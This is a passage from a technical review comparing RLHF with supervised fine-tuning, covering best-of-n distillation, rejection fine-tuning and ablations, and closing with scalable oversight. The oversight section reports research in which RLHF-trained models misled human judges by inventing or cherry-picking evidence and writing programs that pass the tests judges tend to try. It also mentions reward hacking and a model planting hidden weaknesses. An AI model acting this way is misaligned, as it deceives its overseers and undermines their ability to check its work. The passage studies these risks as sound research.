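|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward minus the average reward | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples per sentence | 27.08 |
| SFT on the reference translations | 29.38 |

The reward mattered here, since a constant reward achieved nothing. But SFT on the references scored highest on BLEU, even though the other methods optimised BLEU directly. The policy-gradient methods received only a score for how closely each attempt matched a reference, while SFT trained on the reference itself. Kiegeland and Kreutzer were not trying to beat SFT, and they see reinforcement learning as useful when a developer has rewards but no references. Still, the result fits well with the objection that a score per sentence is a weak substitute for good token labels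 when those exist.

Later translation work had mixed results. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) called the method unstable but used it in a system that set a record on one Chinese–English task. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes gains over stronger baselines as hard to get and mentions a system whose BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not show up in human evaluation.

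### Putting the reward where the fault is

If whole-answer scores assign credit badly, moving the reward closer to the fault should help even when the objective stays the same. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue text without being toxic, with an existing classifier scoring toxicity from 0 to 1. One policy received 1 minus the toxicity score after its last token. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that sentence caused. The sentence rewards add up to a constant minus the toxicity of the whole text, so the two policies have the same objective if later rewards are not discounted.

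The policy trained with one reward per text reduced the average worst-of-four toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.130. The policy trained with a reward per sentence reduced it to 0.081, learned faster and wrote more fluent text. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so where the reward was placed mattered even for short outputs. This is the clearest evidence that giving one score per answer handicaps reinforcement learning.

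Their second experiment, on questions that need a paragraph-length answer, changed more than the placement of rewards. Annotators marked irrelevant phrases, false sentences and missing information, and the team trained a reward model for each kind of fault. For comparison, the same annotators also chose between whole answers. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, while writing an answer takes about fifteen.

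A reward model for missing information ranked pairs of answers correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the one trained on overall preferences. This is also a problem for the objective claim, because a score for the whole answer can't represent what people want if they struggle to judge long answers as a whole. Training on overall preferences still reduced factual errors compared with the SFT model it started from, but it made answers less relevant. The detailed rewards reduced factual errors further without making answers less relevant. In 200 overall comparisons, annotators preferred answers from the model trained on detailed rewards 30.5% of the time and answers from the model trained on overall preferences 24.5% of the time, a margin small enough to be due to chance.

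Detailed rewards are generally harder to collect. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that human preferences for segments of text are difficult to obtain, which helps explain why developers still score whole answers. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) proposes a reward model that scores segments, each a complete unit of meaning.

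### Feedback on steps and on outcomes

Solutions to mathematics problems divide into steps, so researchers can compare labelling each step with labelling each whole answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems. Their reinforcement learning method repeatedly fine-tuned the model on selected samples. The table gives the share of final answers that were wrong, and the share of correct final answers whose reasoning contained a mistake.

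| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then a reward model trained on outcomes | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show that an outcome score doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. Rewarding correct final answers worked almost as well as SFT by that measure, but it also reinforced bad reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer. SFT on written solutions supervised every step and produced sounder steps.

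Yet the outcome-trained reward model did as well as the step-trained one. It learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right, and its predictions agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the outcomes it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warned that it might be specific to the dataset. A model that sees enough outcomes can apparently work out by itself much of the credit each step deserves, as PPO's value model is meant to do. The comparison is a weak test of step labels, though, because the researchers had only 1,560 solutions with labelled steps and started the step-trained reward model from the parameters of the outcome-trained one.

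### Turning one score into many

Two methods from 2026 use the policy itself to assign credit or blame to individual tokens. Hübotter and colleagues use a form of on-policy self-distillation, in which the policy generates an answer and then recomputes each token's probability with feedback added to the prompt. A token gains credit if its probability rises and loses credit if it falls.

In one example, the policy writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback says not to include n. The tokens that cause n to be included become less likely, while most of the others barely change.

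On programming problems, where the feedback included error messages, this method solved 48.8% of test problems and GRPO solved 41.2%. GRPO never saw the error messages, so the gain reflects both better credit assignment and more information. On science questions and tool use, the only feedback was a successful attempt at the same question from the same batch, and the method averaged 70.2% to GRPO's 66.6%. Both methods had the same samples and the same right-or-wrong marks, so this is fairer evidence that better credit assignment helps. After five hours of training, however, the method was ahead of GRPO in only seven of ten combinations of model and task.

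In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had a model revise its own wrong answers and fine-tuned it on 6,000 successful revisions. The fine-tuned model then served as a teacher. It received each new answer with a note on whether the answer was correct, and the policy learned to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. The table shows the average score on eight mathematics and coding benchmarks, with every method given the same amount of computing.

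| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| SFT on a stronger model's solutions | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one score per answer | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| SFT on the model's own revisions | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| The same, then token-level training | 60.3 | 51.5 |

Reinforcement learning with one score per answer beat SFT on a stronger model's solutions by 3.1 and 2.4 points, even though SFT had a label for every token. This fits the objection if scoring whole answers helps more than losing token-level detail hurts, but the two methods also trained on answers from different sources. The token-level stage accounts for only about a quarter of the full method's gain on Qwen3 and a ninth on Olmo 3. The rest came from ordinary SFT on text in which the model had corrected its own mistakes.

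## Fine-tuning on the best of n samples as a test

Much of the gain in the Self-Distillation Zero experiments came from ordinary SFT on the model's own outputs, filtered by a program. This suggests a way to test which parts of reinforcement learning matter. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the policy is trained on it with the usual SFT loss. If the policy improves as much as it does under reinforcement learning, the parts of reinforcement learning that this procedure omits were not needed for the improvement.

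### What the procedure keeps and removes

Best-of-n distillation has four steps:

1. Sample n answers to each prompt from the policy.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring answer and discard the others.
4. Fine-tune the policy on the kept answers with the SFT loss.

Expert iteration repeats these steps, sampling from the updated policy each time.

Fine-tuning on the best of n samples keeps the judge, the model's own samples and selection by a score for the whole answer. It removes explicit negative examples and the policy gradient, with its positive and negative weights. In its plain form it also drops the KL penalty. It replaces the reverse KL with a forward one, because the SFT loss pulls the policy towards the distribution of winning answers. Success therefore shows that none of the removed or replaced parts is essential, but failure doesn't show which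 of them was needed.

Fine-tuning on only the best of n samples lowers the probability of low-scoring answers, even though training never pushes them down directly. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. Choosing the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, the best answer becomes four times as likely, a median answer half as likely, and an answer at the tenth percentile 250 times less likely. A policy that copied the selected answers perfectly would therefore rarely write a bad one.

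### How far selection moves a policy

Suppose that no two answers get the same score, and compare the best of n with one more answer from the same policy. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, so the extra one wins with probability 1/(n + 1). The best of n therefore wins with probability

n / (n + 1)

The KL divergence from the original policy is the average, over winning answers, of the logarithm of the multiplier n·uⁿ⁻¹. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

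log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last column of the table gives the highest win rate that any policy could reach at the same distance. The policy that reaches it multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(c·u), where u is the answer's rank and c is chosen to give that distance. This policy is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with u as the reward.

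| n | Beats a fresh sample | KL divergence, in nats | Highest possible win rate at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 80.4% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.93 | 99.9% |

Picking the best of n samples comes within a point of the best possible win rate. If reinforcement learning beats the distilled policy by much more than that at the same distance from the original model, the distilled policy must have imitated the selected samples poorly. However, these wins are measured by the reward model, and selecting samples with an imperfect reward model improves true quality by less.

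Repeating the procedure moves the policy much further. Without copying errors, two rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect as one round of best-of-16, but need 8 samples per prompt instead of 16. In general, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᵏ. Moving a policy 14 nats, as far as one of Stiennon and colleagues' main policies moved, would take about 3.3 million samples per prompt in a single round, but only 44 in eleven rounds of best-of-4. In practice, copying errors accumulate over the rounds, and the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away.

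### AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared these methods with PPO, starting each from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. They then collected judgements on pairs of this model's answers to 10,000 other instructions. Methods with a reward model could also use 20,000 unlabelled instructions. They ran the experiment once with judgements from paid crowdworkers and once with judgements from 13 simulated annotators, built by prompting OpenAI's models. They flipped a quarter of the simulated training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

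The table gives win rates against Davinci003, an OpenAI model trained with PPO, on 805 instructions. The simulated column uses simulated labels for both training and grading, and the human column uses human labels for both. Each figure has a reported margin of between 0.9 and 1.8 points.

| Method | Simulated feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
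| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best-of-1,024 sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations (starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME: SFT on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark: SFT on the highest-reward group, with a KL penalty | 35.6% | not tested |
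| Binary reward conditioning: SFT on both answers, each labelled as preferred or not | 32.4% | not tested |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The team did not train GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci001, so their two columns differ only in who graded them.

PPO gained 10.1 points over the starting model with simulated feedback and 10.8 with human feedback. Best-of-n sampling gained 8.3 and 6.4. Expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model on best-of-n winners, gained 5.2 and 1.4, and the 1.4 is within the margin of error. Choosing the best of n samples therefore gave better answers, but supervised fine-tuning on those answers kept only part of the improvement. Dubois and colleagues suggest that this is why more complex algorithms such as PPO may be useful.

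Best-of-n sampling also has an advantage over any trained policy, because it can choose among many answers to each test question. Even so, its lead over the starting model was far smaller than the formula suggests. The best of 1,024 samples should beat a fresh one 99.9% of the time when the reward model ranks them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the measured win rates imply that judges would have preferred the best-of-n answer to the SFT model's only about 59% of the time with simulated feedback and 56% with human feedback. The SFT model did benefit from a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose likelier words more often. But the reward model also ranked many answers too highly, and win rates fell when selection or PPO was pushed too far. For the human experiment, the paper gives n as 1,024 in one table and 16 in another.

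The methods' ranking depended on how noisy the judge was. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the varied annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt, over-optimisation disappeared and best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO. So PPO's lead over selection in the main experiment may depend on the reward model's errors as well as on the training algorithm.

Increasing the number of demonstrations to all 52,000 raised the win rate by 2.5 points in simulated evaluation but lowered it by 3.6 points in human evaluation. Binary FeedME, which fine-tunes on the better of two answers as chosen directly by annotators, without a reward model, gained nothing. The paper concludes that learning a reward model may be an important ingredient. However, fine-tuning on the better of two answers moves a policy only 0.19 nats even with perfect copying, so this was a weak test.

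Length probably contributed to the gains from feedback, since both kinds of annotator preferred longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and best-of-16 answers averaged 570. The paper gives 637 "tokens" for PPO, but this must mean characters because the paper capped outputs at 300 tokens.

### Attempts to copy the winners better

Other researchers were working on the same idea at about the time of AlpacaFarm. Dong and colleagues published RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) in 2023. According to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), it also selects the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt. Google DeepMind researchers published ReST the same year. It separates the compute-intensive sampling from the training by generating a large set of answers, then fine-tuning on it several times while raising the reward an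 answer needs to stay in the set.

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, restored the KL penalty. Their method samples a batch of 16 answers, keeps the best according to the reward model and takes one training step on

KL(selected answers ‖ policy) + β · KL(starting model ‖ policy)

before sampling again. Both terms are forward KLs, so ordinary supervised training can minimise them. Without the second term, the loss is the one expert iteration uses.

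Starting from an instruction-tuned LLaMA model, SuperHF reached a higher average reward than PPO, and GPT-4 rated the two methods' answers about equally. The penalty also greatly reduced a form of reward hacking in which the policy's answers to different prompts become similar. SuperHF achieved its gain without explicit negative examples or a policy gradient. But the PPO baseline was unreliable. Across 100 runs with different settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward during training, compared with 85.4% for SuperHF. The comparison shows that supervised training on selected answers is easier to get working, but not whether it would match well-tuned PPO.

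SuperHF did better relative to PPO than expert iteration did in AlpacaFarm. Its penalty, its fresh samples at every step, and a weaker PPO baseline could all have helped.

BOND (best-of-n distillation, Google DeepMind, 2024) trains the policy to match the best-of-n distribution using a mixture of forward and reverse KL, and reaches large n by repeating the distillation with a small n. The mixture brings back the reverse KL that plain distillation removes, so BOND is a less useful ablation even if it matches the best samples more closely.

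### When a program marks the answers

A program can grade answers to mathematics or coding problems as correct or incorrect, so many answers tie and the formula n/(n + 1) no longer applies. Researchers usually fine-tune on every correct answer, a method called rejection fine-tuning. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a model that perfectly matched the distribution of its correct answers would always solve it, and the model's KL divergence from the original policy would be −log p. That is 0.1 nats for a problem the policy solves 90% of the time and 2.3 nats for one it solves 10% of the time.

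Rejection fine-tuning is similar to reinforcement learning. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that RAFT-type methods are policy gradients with a reward of 1 or 0. Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update on fresh samples. The two approaches can still differ in how noisy their updates are, how often they reuse each sample and how much weight they give to hard problems.

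In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Wei Xiong and colleagues tested how much this difference matters. RAFT performed competitively with GRPO and PPO. They found that GRPO's main advantage came from ignoring problems on which every sampled answer was wrong, rather than from its scaling of the rewards. RAFT ignores those problems automatically because it trains only on correct answers. Xiong and colleagues still think wrong answers can be useful, but they recommend more principled ways of using them than training on all of them.

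In Self-Distillation Zero, He and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers, as a baseline. With the same 15,000 questions and equal compute, it averaged 54.3 on eight benchmarks for Qwen3 and 46.7 for Olmo 3, against 53.1 and 44.8 for reinforcement learning. It also beat SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, by 4.3 points for both models. Reinforcement learning led by 3.6 and 6.0 points on held-out questions from the mathematics collection used in training, but rejection fine-tuning made up for this on other benchmarks, particularly LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where it led by 5.4 and 5.8 points. He and colleagues therefore found no sign that reinforcement learning generalises better than rejection fine-tuning.

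Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, measured the effect of also training on wrong answers when the samples are not refreshed. Each starting model answered every training problem eight times, and a program marked the answers. Rejection fine-tuning used only the correct answers. Reward-informed fine-tuning (RIFT) also used the wrong ones, with a weight of −0.2 against +1 for correct answers. For the wrong answers, the loss uses the probability instead of its logarithm, which keeps the penalty from growing without limit. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

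| Model and training problems | Before | SFT on reference solutions | Own correct answers | Correct and wrong (RIFT) | Share of RIFT's gain from correct answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH | 22.5 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 37.0 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH | 29.0 | 28.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 | 85% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MATH | 29.5 | 33.4 | 42.4 | 44.3 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 88% |
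| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, NuminaMath | 29.0 | 39.5 | 45.4 | 48.8 | 83% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 71% |

In five of the six cases, correct answers alone produced 71% to 88% of the gain, close to the four fifths that Chen and colleagues found with fresh samples in their work on negative-aware fine-tuning. A shortage of correct answers doesn't explain the sixth case, because the model had more of them there than on NuminaMath, where it did much better.

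The wrong answers may not account for all of the remaining gain. Liu and colleagues trained the SFT and rejection fine-tuning models at a learning rate of 0.00001 and the RIFT models at 0.000002, and Piskorz and colleagues found that a fivefold difference in learning rate can matter a great deal. The comparison with SFT is also confounded, because SFT had one solution per problem while rejection fine-tuning had up to eight.

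### Copying what reinforcement learning found

SFT can also use answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per problem from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained this way, and kept one correct answer for each. They then fine-tuned the original model on the resulting 14,512 answers. For comparison, they did the same with 15,607 answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model.

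| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 63.6 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 30.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 38.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 23.3 | 50.1 | 58.0 | 45.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 10.9 | 42.9 | 33.8 | 42.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese-language exams) | 40.1 | 43.6 | 42.4 | 36.5 |
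| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 9.2 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 1.1 |

In mathematics, SFT reproduced all of the RL-trained model's gains, so the policy gradient was not needed to teach the skill, though it may have been needed to find the answers used for training. On the twelve tasks outside mathematics, neither SFT model matched reinforcement learning on average, and answers from the RL-trained model were better training data than answers from the stronger model. With one answer per problem, a mixture of 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B did best.

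MMLU-Pro questions offer up to ten choices, so guessing would score about 10%. A score of 1.1% suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the format the benchmark requires, rather than that it knew less. Part of what looks like better generalisation after reinforcement learning may therefore be better formatting.

### The ablations side by side

Another control tests whether more demonstrations could replace reinforcement learning. In *Agent-R²* (2026), SFT on about 3,000 demonstrations brought a 4-billion-parameter model to 45.3% on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 further tasks raised this to 51.0%, while SFT on about 4,000 demonstrations reached 45.5%.

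The table lists the main ablations so far. The third column shows how much of the fuller method's advantage remained after researchers removed the cause in the second column. Percentages are shares of the improvement over the starting model, except for *Agent-R²*, where they are shares of the lead over SFT.

| Test | Cause removed | What remained of the gain | What else it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
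| SFT on the critic's own answers (Sharma and colleagues) | A stronger supervisor for feedback than for SFT | None | One model wrote the answers and graded the results |
| 1,000 extra demonstrations for SFT (*Agent-R²*) | Extra training data | 96% | Only reinforcement learning received rewards |
| SFT on as many answers as reinforcement learning sampled (Hou and colleagues) | A larger number of answers | None | An RL-trained model supplied some of the SFT data |
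| Length-only reward (Singhal and colleagues) | A learned judgement of content | Win rates within 2 points of the learned reward | Answers on WebGPT were about half as long |
| Offline DPO on the same comparisons (Swamy and colleagues) | Fresh samples scored by a reward model | A win rate 10 to 12 points lower | The number and source of the answers |
| Two-word summaries (Swamy and colleagues) | Most of the difficulty of writing | At most 1 point from online training | Little room for early mistakes or varied wording |
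| Online pairs in shuffled order (Tang, Guo and colleagues) | Samples matched to the policy's current stage | Little, on three of four datasets | Nothing but the order |
| Distillation on the teacher's text (Piskorz and colleagues) | The student's own samples | All of it | A teacher's probabilities replaced feedback |
| SFT on preferred answers only (Geng and colleagues) | Rejected answers | None; scores fell below the start | The loss |
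| Correct answers only (Chen and colleagues) | Wrong answers | 85% and 77% of DAPO's gain | The loss, and less varied output |
| Correct answers only, in DAPO (Wu, Wang and colleagues) | Wrong answers | 52% to 98% | Fewer answers in each update |
| Expert iteration (Dubois and colleagues) | Negative examples and the policy gradient | 51% in simulation, 13% with people | No KL penalty |
| Rejection fine-tuning (He and colleagues) | Negative examples and the policy gradient | 136% and 151% | Forward instead of reverse KL |
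| Rejection fine-tuning (Liu and colleagues) | Wrong answers | 21% to 88% | A learning rate five times as high |
| One reward per text (Wu, Hu and colleagues) | Rewards placed near the fault | 56% of the reduction in toxicity | Nothing in the objective |

The table has no row for the claim that people judge better than they write, because nobody has had the same people do both and then trained a policy on each kind of data. It also has no row for exposure bias or for demonstrations that assume knowledge the model lacks, because nobody has compared SFT with RLHF after removing only one of them.

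### Why the shares need not add up

The losses from removing each cause in turn need not add up to 100% of the gain, so a loss is not a measure of that cause's share. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on correct answers only, on wrong answers only and on both. On MATH-500, removing the wrong answers reduced the full gain by 2% and removing the correct ones reduced it by 8%, a total of 10%. On the SynLogic puzzles, removing the wrong answers reduced the gain by 43% and removing the correct ones reduced it by 100%, a total of 143%.

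On MATH-500, either correct or wrong answers alone could produce most of the gain, so removing one kind barely mattered. On SynLogic, the wrong answers helped only alongside correct ones, so part of the gain depended on having both. Removing a cause measures its contribution when all the others are present. Adding the wrong answers alone would instead put their share on SynLogic at zero.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. With two causes there are two orders, so the wrong answers' share is 22% on SynLogic (the average of 0% and 43%) and 47% on MATH-500. The correct answers' shares are 78% and 53%, so the two shares now add up to 100% on each dataset. But this requires training a policy with every combination of causes, and the six differences between SFT and RLHF would need 64 training runs for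 a single model and task.

The shares in the table also come from different models, judges and starting points, and several of the tests changed more than one thing. Win rates can't be added even within one experiment. Converting them to Bradley–Terry scores fixes that, but the causes still overlap.

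## What the answer implies for supervising stronger AI systems

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot do themselves, or can barely check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code that nobody could review well enough to tell whether it is safe to run. Most proposals try to strengthen the human judge, for instance by having a second model point out flaws or by splitting the work into pieces small enough to check. People often cite RLHF's success as a reason for optimism because it seems to show that people can judge work they could not do themselves, but it shows this only if human judgement is what made RLHF succeed.

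### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Jan Leike worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In December 2022, he proposed in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* to build a model that does alignment research while people concentrate on checking its results. The plan saves effort only if evaluating work is easier than producing it, which he considers true in many domains. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Sports fans can tell who is winning, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and managers spend far less time assessing work than employees spend doing it.

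Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time, so the actual rate is about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing papers that get into NeurIPS.

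He also lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Work meant to deceive the evaluator may be much harder to check than honest work. For example, a malicious model could plant a hidden weakness in another model by controlling the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. If code isn't safe to run before it's reviewed, rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw.

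A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an essay about the same plan, objects that training a model to produce proposals that look good to reviewers also rewards it for fooling them. On this view, evaluation loses its advantage as soon as developers optimise against it. A reply says it is very unclear how large the problem is.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, questions Leike's use of consumer products as evidence for his principle. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, an early developer of RLHF, who he thinks expects checking to be easy in general. Wentworth believes that most of the goods in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, have faults he would pay to fix if he knew about them. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Leike treated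 nutritional supplements as an exception, but Wentworth thinks most products are like them. He expects alignment work delegated to AI to fail in the same way, because people don't know what to look for, though he still gives delegation a significant chance of success.

One commenter replied that learning more about popular products mostly reveals good features he hadn't noticed. Another pointed out that someone who writes code can stay within what they understand, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever the writer chose to do.

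Leike and Wentworth could both be right about shopping, since a buyer who misses a refrigerator's faults still couldn't build a better one. The important question for RLHF is how training affects the faults that judges can't see. Suppose judges see one part of an answer's quality perfectly and the rest not at all, and the two parts have a correlation of r across the policy's answers. Choosing the best of 16 answers then raises the visible part by 1.77 standard deviations on average and changes the hidden part by 1.77r. Hidden quality improves if r is positive, as it would be if careful answers tend to be good in both ways. If polishing the visible part takes effort away from the rest, r is negative, and at −0.3 the hidden part gets worse by 0.53 standard deviations. Wentworth's point about manufacturers is a reason to expect a negative r. For Leike's plan to work, either r must be positive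 or the hidden faults must be harmless.

### What each cause would mean

The candidate causes of RLHF's advantage have different consequences for work that people can't judge.

| If the advantage came mainly from | Then on work people can't judge | Strategy this favours |
|---|---|---|
| People judging better than they write | It ends where people can no longer rank answers | Helping people judge |
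| Reward models being easier to train than policies | It lasts if scoring stays simpler than writing | Training reward models on work people can judge and using them on harder work |
| The policy's own samples, or less exposure bias | RLHF's record says little, since neither needs a judge who is better than the writers | Imitating trusted people, with training on the model's own samples |
| Negative examples | People may only need to rank answers they understand | Comparisons between ordinary answers |
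| Scoring whole answers | It lasts if something can score the result | Tasks with checkable results |
| Cheaper comparisons | It shrinks as checking takes longer | Fewer labels, from experts with time to check |
| Demonstrations that assume missing knowledge | It ends where raters stop catching false claims | Fact-checking, and rewards that allow "I don't know" |

### Helping people judge

If judgement is the main cause, better judgement should lead directly to better policies. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, a model's criticisms raised the share of planted flaws that labellers found from 27% to 45%. If two answers differ only in one such flaw, and a judge who misses it guesses, the judge picks the better answer 63.5% of the time alone and 72.5% with the criticisms. The expected gain from choosing among 16 answers then rises from 0.73 to 1.15 standard deviations, according to the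 best-of-n formula.

That calculation assumes that judges are equally accurate before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by current standards. The models either answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for their answer, or wrote a program. People judged whether outputs from before and after RLHF were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so reading one in full would have required more than 1,000 words a minute.

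RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs more often after it. The table's last column covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general user votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
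| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

When the reward was based on judgements of similar answers, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people tended to try.

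Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the passages so short that the policy couldn't have worked out the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions, and it never gave the passages to the reward models. When they reran the setting based on user votes, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. When they then used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

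The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in RLHF software. They say they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate judges with no time to check a long text.

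The original result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to prevent. But it doesn't represent a stronger AI system well, because the policy usually lacked the information too. Neither team paired a policy that could read the whole passage with a reward model that couldn't.

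That missing condition would be a good place to start testing assisted evaluation. Researchers would train one policy on people's unaided judgements and another on judgements made with a model's criticisms, using tasks whose answers experts can check but the judges can't. Burns and colleagues call this kind of design "sandwiching". They should measure how often judges accept wrong answers both before and after training, because assistance works only if the judges' error rate stays down while the policy optimises against them.

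Rubrics, which list specific criteria for judges to mark one at a time, may also help. Wu, Hu and colleagues' reward model for missing information ranked answers far more accurately than their model of overall preferences did. But a rubric covers only the faults its writer thought of, so rubrics don't resolve Wentworth's objection.

### Imitating people the developer trusts

On-policy data, negative examples and whole-answer scoring could each have helped RLHF even if people did not recognise answers better than their own. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, used self-distillation to train a policy on its own samples, with demonstrations as the only supervision. If such methods recover most of RLHF's advantage, a developer could collect demonstrations from trusted experts and skip the preference comparisons. The policy would then not be rewarded for fooling a judge, because nobody would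 grade its answers. But it may never do better than the experts.

Burns and colleagues found that this limit is less firm than it sounds. They used a small model as the supervisor, in place of a person, and a much larger model as the student. The supervisor learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, on which the student trained. They also trained the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and measured

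gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 language-understanding datasets, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. It typically recovered about half the gap between that supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when the labels disagreed. For the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

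The student can do this because it already knows things from pretraining that the supervisor doesn't. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses the effect as drawing out this latent knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that is right 60% of the time could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88% of questions, which leaves the student room to surpass the supervisor. It would have no such room if it knew only things the supervisor also knew.

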